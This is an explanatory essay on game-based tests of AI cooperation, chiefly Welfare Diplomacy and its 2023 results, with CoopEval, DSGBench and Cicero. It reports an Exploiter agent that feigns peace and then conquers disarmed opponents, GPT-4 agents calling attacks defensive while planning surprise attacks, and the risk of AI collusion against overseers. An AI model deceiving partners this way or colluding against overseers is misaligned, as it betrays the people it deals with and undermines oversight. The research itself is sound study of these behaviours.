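CoopEval's results suggest trying DeepMind's remedy of a series of games against the same opponents before its remedy of a record of how each agent treated strangers, at least for language models of this kind. Such a record would also be harder to interpret in Diplomacy, because an attack on an ally might be a betrayal, a punishment or a response to an attack that the record doesn't explain.

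We can learn little about broken promises from the high score for contracts. CoopEval's contracts don't forbid any action, but the payments are automatic, so a player who defects can't avoid paying. Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding promises because defection remains each player's best action even if the players talk. Their contracts most resemble DeepMind's idea of a court. A payment can compensate the victim at the cheat's expense, whereas a Sanctioning Agent has to give up some of its own chance of winning to punish a cheat.

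The theorem doesn't apply to Standard Diplomacy as a whole either, because it requires an outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium, and a zero-sum game has no such outcome.

CoopEval's simulated selection is also a weaker test than the Learned Deviator. It changes how common the six models are, but no model develops a new way to cheat, whereas DeepMind's team searched specifically for a strategy that would beat their defense. Tewolde lists deceptive and exploitative opponents among the things future work still has to test.

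Retaliation is also much easier in these games. With the reputation mechanisms, models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against players who had just defected. Defecting is also the best selfish move in a single round, so punishing this way requires no sacrifice or planning. In Diplomacy, Turkey can punish Austria only by finding an attack that works and giving up better moves elsewhere.

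## Welfare Diplomacy's rules and the theory behind them

Contracts and sanctions can change who benefits in Standard Diplomacy, but they can't raise the total that all seven players compete for. Welfare Diplomacy changes the payoffs so that everyone can do well at once. Mukobi and colleagues designed it to measure cooperative capability, which in practice they treat as the ability to reach outcomes good for the whole group. The skills they have in mind include finding deals that benefit everyone, designing agreements that players have reason to keep, and settling disputes over which good deal to choose.

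### What a test of cooperation needs

Mukobi and colleagues set three criteria for a game that tests these skills:

- All the players can do better by working together, and each has a selfish reason to do so. One way to meet this is to have some Nash equilibria that are Pareto improvements on others. Reaching the best outcomes should also take real cooperative skill.
- Skilled play depends more on cooperating with everyone than on betraying people or ganging up on them.
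- Players face bargaining problems. They disagree about which good and stable outcome to choose, and if they can't settle, they may end up with one that is worse for all of them.

They argue that Standard Diplomacy fails all three. They say it fails the first because its payoffs are zero-sum, but that depends on how draws are scored. The rulebook specifies only that survivors share equally in a draw. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, a 2019 debate on the webDiplomacy forum, a player called captainmeme argued that this needn't be zero-sum. If a win were worth 100 points and any draw gave each survivor 10, a seven-way draw would be a Pareto improvement on a three-way draw, because four more players would get 10 points and nobody would lose any.

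That scoring would let all seven players gain by cooperating, but it wouldn't test much, because their best plan would be to pick a winner at random and let that player win. This would average 14.3 points each, compared with 10 for a seven-way draw. Captainmeme also accepts that long-running rankings need zero-sum scores, because otherwise people could climb just by playing more games. AI researchers usually measure win rates or shares of a fixed total, so the criticism holds for Standard Diplomacy as they score it.

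Under such scoring, the sum of the players' payoffs is fixed, so their product only measures how evenly they divided the total. The product is highest in a seven-way draw and zero if any player gets nothing.

The argument about skilled play rests partly on Mukobi and colleagues' prediction that good players of Standard Diplomacy will put a lot of effort into deception. Kramár and colleagues' Learned Deviator kept nearly all its contracts, so strong play doesn't always need frequent betrayal. But Standard Diplomacy would fail this criterion even if every player were honest, because whatever two allies gain comes from the other five players.

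The failure on bargaining follows from the zero-sum payoffs. Because no outcome is worse than another for all seven players, they lose nothing as a group when they can't agree. Smaller groups still have bargaining problems, as Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Turkey and Austria can both lose out if they fail to agree on how to divide the gains from taking Rumania, but Russia benefits.

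### The three rule changes

Welfare Diplomacy keeps the map, the units and the way moves work. It changes three things:

1. After each Winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to the number of supply centers they own minus the number of units they have.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and controlling 18 centers doesn't end it.
3. Each player tries to maximize their own Welfare Points, and there is no winner.

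If $C_{i,t}$ and $U_{i,t}$ are player $i$'s centers and units after Winter of year $t$, the player's final score in a game of $T$ years is

$$W_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (C_{i,t} - U_{i,t})$$

In Winter, players can also disband units they are entitled to keep. Players cannot lose points they have earned. If the players own all 34 centers and have no units, they earn a combined 34 points a year.

The third rule keeps the game from becoming a contest like Standard Diplomacy. If players cared about finishing ahead of the others, one player's point would again be everyone else's loss. The instructions for language models therefore explain that the aim is to get as many points as possible, not to outscore the other players.

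Here is an invented example. Austria owns six centers with eight years left to play, and Turkey may attack at some point. Austria can keep six, four or no units, and it always disbands whatever remains in the last Winter, when nobody can attack any more. Suppose six units can defend everything and four units lose one center but hold the rest. Without any units, Austria loses three centers in the year of the attack and the other three a year later. It never rebuilds. Its final scores are:

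| Austrian units | No attack | Attack in year 5 | Attack in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Four | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| None | 48 | 27 | 9 |

For example, if Austria has four units and Turkey attacks in year 5, Austria earns two points in each of the first four years, one in each of the next three, and five in the last. Austria does best with no units if peace lasts long enough, even if Turkey eventually takes everything. If Turkey attacks early, Austria does better with a moderate army. Six units do worst in every column, although a large army might have discouraged Turkey from attacking.

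Now suppose that Turkey also owns six centers and has no units. In Winter of year 4 it builds three units, uses them to take three Austrian centers in each of the next two years, and then disbands them. Turkey finishes with 63 points instead of 48, and Austria with 27 instead of 48. The two countries together lose six points because Turkey kept three units for two Winters. Peace gives them a higher combined score, but Austria needs some way to prevent Turkey from gaining points by attacking.

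### Mutual disarmament in a toy game

Mukobi and colleagues expect Welfare Diplomacy to have equilibria in which players take the neutral centers and then disarm on a schedule that gives nobody a reason to attack. They prove that such equilibria exist in a much simpler game.

With six players, the toy board has six neutral provinces in the middle, all adjacent to each other. Each one also connects to a single player's home province, which borders nothing else. All twelve provinces are supply centers, and each player starts with one unit at home. Players follow a plan with a chosen disarmament year $k$:

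1. In year 1, every player takes the neutral center next to their home.
2. Nobody gives any more orders until Winter of year $k$, when every player disbands their unit.
3. If someone departs from the plan, the others take that player's centers, so that departing doesn't pay.

Each player owns two centers from year 1 onward. They earn one point a year while they keep their unit and two points a year from year $k$, for a total of

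$$(k-1) + 2(T-k+1) = 2T-k+1$$

In a ten-year game, each player gets 20 points if everyone disarms in year 1 and 11 if everyone waits until year 10. Mukobi and colleagues give the same formula in their appendix, but in the main text they write that players who wait until the end earn points only in the last round. That is a mistake, because a player with two centers and one unit earns a point in each of the first nine years. It would be true if each player had built a second unit in year 1, but the plan includes no such order. The theorem still holds, since disarming earlier is still better, but the main text implies that disarming immediately earns ten times as much as waiting, when it earns a little less than twice as much.

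Theorem 1 states that, with at least six players, the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every $k$ from 1 to $T$ except $k = T-2$. Disarming in any year is also a Pareto improvement on disarming a year later. A ten-year game therefore has nine of these equilibria, and a group's score indicates how good an equilibrium the group found, as the first criterion requires.

### Why the plan needs punishment

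The effect of threatening punishment depends on when the players plan to disarm. If they all plan to wait until year 10, the only tempting change is to disarm early. A player who does so in year 3 gains one point, but two others still have units nearby and can take both of that player's centers in year 4. The threat of attack therefore keeps everyone armed in this equilibrium.

A plan for all players to disarm in year 1 is risky because one of them could keep a unit or build another and take undefended centers. The others would have no units to fight with until they rebuilt the following Winter. To stop the attacker, they must notice the attack, give up points to build units and coordinate their moves. Mukobi and colleagues argue that the better equilibrium therefore requires more cooperative capability.

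The delay before the others can respond also explains the excluded case. Suppose a game lasts ten years and everyone is supposed to disarm in year 8. One player builds a second unit instead:

| Year | Points under the plan | Cheat's centers | Cheat's units after Winter | Cheat's points | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | +1 |

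The victims rebuild in Winter of year 9, but in year 10 they can't always prevent the cheat from finishing with four centers. The cheat ends with 14 points instead of 13. If everyone had disarmed in year 7, the game would have lasted one more year after this point, and the others could have taken all four centers. The cheat would then have earned nothing that year instead of two points, and would have lost a point by cheating instead of gaining one. If everyone had disarmed in year 9, the cheat would have had only one year to take centers and would have broken even.

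A threat can sustain a Nash equilibrium even if the players making it wouldn't want to carry it out, as long as it would work if they did. Mukobi and colleagues note that their equilibria may not be subgame perfect, because a player may score more by leaving the punishment to others. A player forgoes a point a year for each unit they keep, so five players who each keep a new unit for two Winters give up ten points between them, not counting any centers they recover. The same free-rider problem threatens sanctions in DeepMind's contract games.

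The punishers can also choose whether to attack for the rest of the game or forgive the offender and disarm again. Forgiveness leads to higher welfare, but the players then have to rebuild trust.

### Choosing between unequal equilibria

In the first toy game, disarming in year 1 gives everyone the same score, so players have nothing to argue about. The game in Theorem 2 has a seventh player, whose home borders the same neutral center as another player's home. We'll call these two players Ann and Ben. There are seven homes but only six neutral centers.

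If Ben takes the shared center and everyone disarms in the first Winter, Ann earns one point a year and everyone else earns two. In a ten-year game, Ann gets 10 points and Ben gets 20. If Ann takes it, their scores are reversed. Mukobi and colleagues prove that both outcomes are Nash equilibria, except in three-year games, and that both are Pareto-efficient, so no change could help one player without hurting another. Ann and Ben could also both try to enter the center every year, but neither would get in because neither would have support. Each would have one center and one unit, and earn nothing until they disbanded their units at the end.

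This is a bargaining problem because even a bad compromise is much better for both players than no agreement. A skilled pair could also share the center. Ben could hold it for five years, and Ann could build a unit in Winter of year 5, move it into the center the next year and then disband it. Ben would get 15 points and Ann 14, so sharing lowers their combined score by only one point. Ann would have to convince the others that the new unit wasn't the start of an attack, and Ben would have to keep his promise to let it in. The theorem doesn't cover deals like this, but they are a good example of what Welfare Diplomacy is meant to measure.

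Sharing would be even easier if Ben could give Ann Welfare Points. Mukobi and colleagues considered letting players trade points but decided against it after mixed reactions from Diplomacy players.

Similar disputes are likely on the full map. The 34 centers can't be divided equally among the seven powers, so if six have five each, the seventh has only four. The paper gives the example of the Balkans, where Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy could all want a larger share of Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece.

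### Other ways to score the game

Diplomacy players already use several scoring systems, and a smaller change to one of these might have been enough. Mukobi and colleagues considered three alternatives, two of them already familiar. The first, which *Tournament Scoring* (2020) calls draw-size scoring, gives equal shares to the survivors of a draw. The second, sum-of-squares scoring, bases shares on squared center counts. The third ends the game after a fixed number of turns and gives each player a score that rises more slowly the more centers they have, such as the square root of their center count.

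The table below shows how each would score the earlier example of three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers. It also includes a rule that divides a draw in direct proportion to centers, which teccles (2020) proposed on the webDiplomacy forum in *Scoring systems*.

| Scoring rule | 17 centers | 10 centers | 7 centers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Proportional | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1 |
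| Sum-of-squares | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Square root | 4.12 | 3.16 | 2.65 | 9.93 |

The first three scoring rules lead to quite different games. Draw-size scoring rewards two strong players for eliminating a third player, because each then gets half the points instead of one third. Sum-of-squares scoring rewards a leader for keeping its rivals small and divided. In the 2019 debate, a player called Peregrine Falcon objected that someone with 17 centers can get 85 percent of the points without winning, while a player with one center may get as little as 1/546. In another forum discussion, *Moderate scoring systems*, a player complained that sum-of-squares scoring gives powers with one or two centers almost no reason to fight for survival. Under both systems the players' scores always add up to 1, so Mukobi and colleagues rejected them as zero-sum. The proportional rule has the same problem.

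The square-root rule isn't zero-sum. If the same three players had 12, 11 and 11 centers, their total score would rise from 9.93 to 10.10. The rule also makes fighting less attractive, since losing a center lowers a player's score by more than gaining one raises it. But the effect is small. A player with five centers who takes an even chance of gaining or losing one lowers their expected score only from 2.236 to 2.225, so a stronger version of the rule would probably be necessary.

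Mukobi and colleagues rejected this option because they suspected it would make cooperation too easy. Players could take the neutral centers and then leave their armies in place for most of the game. Keeping units doesn't lower a player's score under this rule, so nobody has to disarm, trust a neighbor or agree on a schedule. They didn't test this, but their reasoning is sound. Once the players own all 34 centers, they can all gain only by avoiding risky fights, whereas in Welfare Diplomacy they can also gain by removing units.

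### From the toy board to the real map

The theorems are about the toy game, and the claim that the full game has similar equilibria is only a conjecture. Punishment is unusually easy on the toy board because all the neutral provinces are adjacent, so every player can quickly reach anyone who cheats. On the real map, England can do little to stop Turkey from taking Austrian centers, and the game may be nearly over by the time English fleets arrive.

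The proofs also cover only cases where one player cheats at a time. Two neighbors who secretly rearm together may be able to defeat a response that would stop either of them alone. The proofs assume that each player knows what all the others plan to do, including how they would respond to an attack. Players in a real game have to work this out from conversation or each other's moves.

To learn how people might play the full game, Mukobi and colleagues posted the rules and twelve questions on Reddit, two Diplomacy websites and several Discord servers, with small prizes for the best answers. None of the respondents had played the variant, so their answers are informed guesses. Respondents expected players to build armies and expand early, make more disarmament deals in the middle of the game and disband heavily near the end. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would make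 an early agreement and never break it, and they doubted that disbanding every unit would work well.

This suggests that experienced players wouldn't expect universal disarmament. It doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which shows only that universal disarmament can be stable once everyone expects it. The respondents also thought the new rules would favor England, France, Russia and Turkey over Austria and Germany. If they are right, an evaluator has to consider which country an agent played, as in Standard Diplomacy.

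Some of them worried about stalemate lines, which are defensive positions that no attack can break. One pointed out that a country could reach such a line, disband its spare units and "farm welfare points for the rest of the game". For example, a power with ten centers behind a line of six units would earn four points a year without needing to talk to anyone. A player in *Moderate scoring systems* had already complained in 2022 that people too often set up stalemate lines instead of trying to win. In Standard Diplomacy, players who reach a stalemate can agree to a draw, but a game of Welfare Diplomacy continues until its final year.

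A player can therefore score well without much cooperation, but it is harder to raise the group's score this way. If all seven players guard about five centers each with three units, each earns about two points a year, compared with nearly five if they all disarm. Most respondents didn't expect the new rules to make games boring.

### Betrayal and skilled play

The new payoffs also change when betrayal is worthwhile. In Standard Diplomacy, taking an eighteenth center wins the game. In Welfare Diplomacy, it is worth one point for each year that remains. Suppose everyone has disarmed except one player, who secretly plans to keep a single unit through the last $m$ Winters before the final one and take an undefended center every year. The unit costs $m$ points, and the first captured center pays $m$ points, the next $m-1$, and so on. If nobody resists, the player's net gain is

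$$(1 + 2 + \dots + m) - m = \frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

The gain from betrayal is zero if it starts in the last year, one point if it starts with two years left and ten points if it starts with five years left. Players therefore gain most from betraying others early, when the victims have more time to retaliate. This is roughly the reverse of DeepMind's contract games, where the Learned Deviator did best by waiting until its victims were too weak to respond.

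However, a player who has kept a unit for defense can attack with it in the last Fall without giving up any more points. Taking an undefended center then gains the player a point, and nobody can retaliate. The respondents still expected players to stab each other near the end, and this calculation suggests they are right wherever some players are still armed. An evaluator could look at the final year separately to see whether an agent that has been peaceful for nine years stays peaceful when it can't be punished.

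Welfare Diplomacy removes the largest reward for betrayal, which helps it meet the criterion on skilled play but makes it a weaker test of loyalty. An agent that won't break a promise for one or two points might still break one to win outright.

No one can yet say with confidence what skilled play looks like, because Welfare Diplomacy has no community of experienced human players. Mukobi and colleagues list this as a disadvantage, mainly because developers used large collections of human games to build the best agents for Standard Diplomacy. They hope that future agents will be good enough at cooperating to need little human data. But the lack of experts makes their second criterion hard to check. Experts might find a way to exploit disarmed neighbors that neither they nor the forum users thought of, and skilled play would then depend on betrayal. The games so far have mostly been between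 AI agents. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), for example, uses games with the same three rule changes to study translation errors.

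## Welfare Diplomacy's tests of cooperation and exploitability

In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models in Welfare Diplomacy. They measured how well each model did when copies of it played all seven countries, and how much a player could gain by turning against a group of those copies. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they are still useful for understanding what the two scores measure.

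### The 2023 games

Three of the models were OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a base version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The others were Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude Instant 1.2, and Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. None had special training for the game. Before each round of messages, a model received a prompt with the rules, summaries of earlier conversations, this turn's messages, the last three turns' orders, and a list of all units and where they could go. It replied with private reasoning, its planned orders and its messages to other players.

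Games lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Most games used more than three million tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the team ran only five games per condition.

The prompt also included strategic advice that a country needs some military power to defend itself and enforce agreements, but that one with strong peaceful alliances "might do well to actively disband" some units. It described Welfare Points as an investment in the welfare of citizens.

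### Root Nash welfare

To score a group, the team divided each player's Welfare Points by the number of years, multiplied the seven results together and took the seventh root:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{7} u_i\right)^{1/7}$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s average number of points per year. For an upper limit, the team wrote a script called Optimal Prosocial, in which the players peacefully divide the neutral centers in the first year and disband every unit that Winter. Six countries then earn 5 points a year and Italy earns 4, so the root Nash welfare is

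$$(5^6 \times 4)^{1/7} \approx 4.84$$

If Italy earned nothing and the others still earned 5, the score would be

$$(5^6 \times 0)^{1/7} = 0$$

The ordinary average would fall only from 4.86 to 4.29. Root Nash welfare therefore heavily penalizes a group that leaves one player with nothing. A country can score zero because of war or because it keeps as many units as centers every Winter. But a country that disarms early and loses everything halfway through the game keeps the points it has earned, so its average stays above zero.

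A sample game in the paper's appendix shows how a peaceful group can still score badly. After two Winters, the players had 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, which gives a root Nash welfare of 1.61. Nobody was fighting, but 12 units remained on the board and six centers were still neutral. France had an army next to Spain and a fleet next to both Spain and Portugal. It announced that the army would hold and the fleet would sail into the North Atlantic. Taking Spain and Portugal could have earned France another 16 points by the end of the game without hurting any other player.

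### Scores by model

GPT-4 had the highest root Nash welfare and Claude Instant 1.2 the lowest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 both beat a baseline that chose actions at random, but many of the other agents matched it or did worse. The paper's introduction says that most of the agents attained high welfare, which seems too generous given these results.

The random baseline is surprisingly hard to beat. Random players probably disband some units by chance, and they rarely match a support order to an attack, so they seldom conquer each other.

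The larger models tended to do better than the smaller ones, and Mukobi and colleagues suspected that cooperative ability improves with size. They didn't test this properly, partly because of the cost.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 disarmed steadily, while Llama 2 captured no new centers and then seemed to alternate between disbanding many units and rebuilding them.

To check that the models could play at all, the team averaged three numbers: the share of replies in the correct format, the share of orders that were legal, and the share of centers that somebody owned. Most models scored well on this measure of basic proficiency, but it is a low bar. The players own 22 of the 34 centers at the start, so seven agents that did nothing except order their units to hold would score

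$$\frac{1 + 1 + 22/34}{3} \approx 0.88$$

They would also earn no Welfare Points, since they would never have fewer units than centers. A model with a high proficiency score could therefore still have earned low welfare through bad play rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

### An agent that waits and then attacks

The second test measures whether a group's peace is stable. Mukobi and colleagues built an agent called the Exploiter by combining GPT-4 with FPPI-2, the no-press agent that Anthony and colleagues had trained to win Standard Diplomacy. They had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well. The Exploiter plays in three stages:

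1. It plays as an ordinary GPT-4 agent.
2. Once the other players have ten or fewer units, or after three years if that comes sooner, it starts using FPPI-2 to capture centers.
3. Once an Exploiter has captured more than ten centers, or when two years remain, it goes back to playing as GPT-4, disbands its units and collects Welfare Points.

One or two Exploiters played against copies of the model under test. The exploitability score is

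$$E = \max_{C}\; \min_{i \in C} \left(u_i^{\text{exploit}} - u_i^{\text{self-play}}\right)$$

where $C$ is the set of countries that the Exploiters play. For each Exploiter, the team subtracted the same country's average score in the five self-play games. If there were two Exploiters, they used the smaller of the two gains. They then took the highest result from five different sets of countries. Gray and colleagues' measure for no-press agents averages over all the seats, whereas this one reports only the most successful attack.

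Taking the smaller gain means that a second Exploiter can lower the score, even if the two do more damage together. Here is an invented example, in total Welfare Points:

| Exploiters | Gain over self-play | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 24 | 24 |
| Turkey | 14 | 14 |
| Germany and Turkey | 18 and 9 | 9 |
| France and Russia | 15 and 11 | 11 |

The score is lower with two Exploiters (11) than with one (24) because the two have to share the conquered centers and the score counts only the less successful partner. Each pair still gains more in total than Germany does alone.

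The real games had the same pattern. A single Exploiter profited at the others' expense. Two Exploiters conquered more of the map, but the score was lower. The team hadn't designed them to work together and gave them countries that weren't neighbors.

The exact scores are unreliable because the team played only one game with each set of Exploiters and reported the best result. Even if attacking gained nothing on average, the best of five games would typically show a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations.

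Attacking also benefits a player only if most of the others don't attack. When Exploiters filled all seven seats, their root Nash welfare was lower than that of seven ordinary GPT-4 agents.

### How GPT-4 reacted to an attack

Mukobi and colleagues describe two games in which the Exploiters did especially well against GPT-4. GPT-4 made striking mistakes in these games, though it played near its worst in them.

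In the first game, the Exploiter played Germany. By Spring 1905, Germany had captured an English home center and built three new units. England had no units left, but wrote in its private reasoning that it was "heartening" to see all the powers, including Germany, upholding their non-aggression pacts. France had a single unit and told Germany it was glad their peaceful coexistence was continuing. By Winter, Germany had taken home centers from both England and France. Austria noted that Germany's aggression was worrying, then disbanded its only unit.

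In the second game, the Exploiters played France and Russia. In Fall 1905, French units stood on Germany's border, and Munich was empty. Germany noticed the aggressive moves but planned to hold all its units as a signal of peace, because it expected enough support from its allies. It never made a plan with them, and France took Munich. Russia drove an Austrian unit out of Budapest, and Austria responded by disbanding a fleet and urging everyone else to consider disbanding too. A year later, Russia had captured every Turkish center, and Turkey wrote that it had maximized its Welfare Points by disbanding all its units.

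These players could have rebuilt in Winter before they lost their home centers, and several neighbors could have defended together. GPT-4's agents agreed to disarm, as players do in the toy game's equilibria, but without the punishment that keeps those equilibria stable. They had been told in their prompt that agreements need some power behind them.

Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the cooperative capability to punish defectors. That seems right for the German player, who wanted help from allies but never arranged it. It is less clear for players who never recognized an attack, since they may have been able to organize a defense if they had noticed it.

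### Why a peaceful group may not be skilled

High welfare in self-play requires much less skill than one might expect. Suppose seven agents ignore each other completely, never leave home and disband every unit in the first Winter. Six countries earn 3 points a year and Russia earns 4, for a root Nash welfare of

$$(3^6 \times 4)^{1/7} \approx 3.13$$

A score of 3.13 is about 65 percent of the maximum, and agents can reach it without making any agreements. A score below 3.13 is therefore not evidence of successful bargaining.

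GPT-4's agents did little bargaining. In one game, Austria told Turkey that it planned to take both Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria let Turkey have it. This was a sensible way to avoid a fight, but the designers had expected serious disputes over how to divide the centers in the Balkans. An agent that always gives way would do well in a group like this but badly against a tough negotiator.

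Some of the peacefulness may have come from the prompt. The team tested 11 changes to it. One option in their code renames Welfare Points "Oppression Points". To save money, they ran the full set of changes on Claude Instant 1.2, the model with the lowest welfare. Some changes raised its welfare, but never to the level of random play. They also tried a few of the changes on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, where welfare stayed the same or fell. These tests don't show how peaceful GPT-4 would have been with a prompt that gave only the rules and the goal.

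Agents also reach agreement more easily when they play with copies of themselves. All seven agents had the same training and nearly the same instructions, so if one tended to disarm, the others probably did too. DORA, the no-press agent that learned without human games, had a similar advantage when it played with copies of itself but lost it when it played with unfamiliar agents. Mukobi and colleagues recommend testing agents in mixed groups as well.

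### Captured centers in the two games

The team also had agents play Standard Diplomacy with the same prompts, minus the instructions for Welfare Diplomacy. Players captured centers from one another at a much higher rate in Standard Diplomacy.

GPT-4 also talked and reasoned differently in the two games. In the five Welfare Diplomacy self-play games that the team examined, its agents didn't consider attacking anyone. In Standard Diplomacy, England planned to "play along with Germany" while preparing a possible surprise attack. Russia asked Austria to make Galicia a demilitarized zone. Austria answered that its army was leaving Galicia for Ukraine, which is Russian territory in the game, and called this defensive. Austria then ordered another army into Galicia. GPT-4 always described its attacks in Standard Diplomacy as defensive. Even these games had very little conflict by human standards.

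The comparison shows that GPT-4 wasn't peaceful in every setting. It adapted to the goal it was given, which makes its peaceful behavior in Welfare Diplomacy look less like a fixed disposition. But the rules and instructions changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Disarmament also partly explains the lower capture rate, because players with fewer units can capture fewer centers. The measure has smaller problems too, such as counting centers that players give away willingly, although the team saw no sign of such trades.

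Mukobi and colleagues use this result to argue that Welfare Diplomacy gives players less reason to develop skills that undermine cooperation. The Exploiter's success complicates the argument, because the highest-scoring known strategy against opponents that don't defend themselves was to make peace, wait for them to disarm and then conquer them. A developer who trained an agent to maximize its own points against such opponents could easily end up with one that is skilled at betrayal.

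### What a fixed attacker can miss

Barring luck, a high exploitability score shows that at least one attack works, but a low score would show only that this Exploiter had failed. FPPI-2 learned to win Standard Diplomacy, so it doesn't look for the attack that earns the most Welfare Points. Like any no-press agent, it also can't persuade a neighbor to leave a border undefended.

The Exploiter's timing is also fixed. It begins to disarm when two years remain, so it never tests for attacks in the last Fall, when nobody can punish them. An agent could learn to stay armed during the middle years and disband soon afterwards, which would work well against this Exploiter but leave the agent vulnerable to a later attack.

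Another problem with comparing models is that Exploiters use GPT-4 during their peaceful stages, whichever model they play against. An Exploiter that replaces one copy of a weaker model may gain points partly because GPT-4 is better at taking neutral centers and disbanding at the right time. A fairer test would also put an ordinary GPT-4 agent in that seat and subtract the points it gains without attacking from the Exploiter's gain.

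The two scores are still more useful together than separately. High welfare with high exploitability, as with GPT-4, suggests agents that cooperate with their copies but can't protect that cooperation from an attacker. Low welfare with low exploitability could describe agents that keep large armies and never trust anyone. An agent would need high welfare and low exploitability to show that it can make a good agreement last, and even then an evaluator should test it against several kinds of attacker.

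### Cooperation and collusion

Mukobi and colleagues say that future work should find a measurable difference between cooperation and collusion. Root Nash welfare can't provide this. Suppose six players gang up on Italy, leave it with one center and divide the other 33 equally. If everyone then disarms and we ignore the cost of the war, the score is

$$(5.5^6 \times 1)^{1/7} \approx 4.31$$

This is lower than the 4.84 for a fair division, but much higher than the 3.13 for seven countries that stay at home and disarm. An evaluator who saw only these scores would rank the gang above the harmless players. The evaluator could see what had happened by checking the lowest individual score and the number of captured centers.

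The team acknowledges that nobody has a clear way to build AI systems' cooperative skills without also helping them collude against the people overseeing them. They also warn that developers might overfit to the benchmark, producing systems that seem more cooperative in tests than they are in use.

They also mention the limitation that both scores depend only on points. A systematic study of the messages and private reasoning could show whether a player disarmed because of a credible agreement, because it expected others to defend it, or because it failed to notice an invasion. The examples from GPT-4's games suggest that such a study would be well worth doing.

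### Later tests

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included Welfare Diplomacy as one of six strategy games. It reused the 2023 prompt with two rounds of messages instead of three. Each model played ten matches per scenario against either built-in programs or GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

The measures for Diplomacy were different: a player's number of centers, welfare score, betrayal rate, share of the game spent in alliances, and total length of those alliances. The published scores combine these with results from other games, so they don't show how well each model did in Welfare Diplomacy alone.

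| Model | Strategic planning | Social reasoning | Team collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.9 | 60.2 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 83.3 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 51.9 | 68.2 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.5 | 40.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.9 | 74.3 | 26.2 |

A sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored zero in all three columns because it couldn't produce valid actions. The strategic planning column includes centers and welfare from Diplomacy and results from StarCraft II, Civilization and Stratego. The other two columns combine Diplomacy with Werewolf, a game about finding hidden enemies.

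These numbers are weak evidence about cooperation. Two countries that stay allied while they destroy a third would do well on both alliance measures. The definition of the betrayal rate doesn't specify whether to divide by a player's diplomatic actions or by all its actions. Two betrayals would be 10 percent of 20 diplomatic actions but only 1 percent of 200 total actions. As written, the scoring formula also gives a higher social reasoning score to a player that betrays others more often, though the team's code may correct for this.

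The individual games are more informative. In one, Turkey kept disbanding units while the other powers were building them. Tang and colleagues blame the model's poor use of memory, but Turkey's points kept rising in the part of the game they describe, so disbanding may have been risky without being a mistake. In another, Germany decided after Russian attacks that complete disarmament was "no longer feasible" and discussed rebuilding with Austria, England and France so that they could defend themselves and retake Budapest. GPT-4's worst games in 2023 lacked this kind of joint response. One example can't show how common it was, but it shows that a language model with almost the same prompt could recognize an attack and start to organize against it.

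In 2026, Mohammed and colleagues had seven copies of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, play four-year games with five rounds of messages per turn. When all the players used English, welfare was high and there was little conflict. Across different languages and translation systems, welfare stayed fairly stable while conflicts and failed orders varied more, which again suggests that measuring welfare alone can miss coordination problems.

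These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the first years, when players are still armed, make up a larger share of a four-year game. The original Exploiter would also need new timing, since it may wait three years to attack and stops when two years remain. Mohammed and colleagues' four measures cover welfare, conflicts and failed orders, but not whether Gemma's agents would defend themselves. Newer models may not be as trusting as GPT-4 was, since the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas.

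## The same players with and without messages

DeepMind's contract negotiators clearly beat silent agents, but their deals in that test were binding. The effect of ordinary conversation is harder to determine because players can break their word and partners may not listen. Since 2022, researchers have studied this effect by measuring persuasion directly and by having the same agents play with and without messages.

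### How Cicero negotiates

Meta's Cicero was the first AI agent to play full-press Diplomacy at a human level. It combines a planning module with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. A turn works roughly like this:

1. A network predicts each player's orders from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero.
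2. The planning module adjusts the predictions with piKL, the search method that balances expected score against human habits, and chooses Cicero's own orders.
3. For each player it wants to talk to, Cicero also picks the orders it would most like that player to give, out of those the player might plausibly agree to.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

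Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan when time runs out. Its messages are mostly honest because it bases each one on the orders it currently intends to give, although it may change those orders later.

Messages affect Cicero's moves. In one position, Cicero, playing France, offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees to leave the English Channel, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will retreat, pulls back its own fleet and moves its armies off the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks France to abandon Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps the armies where they are.

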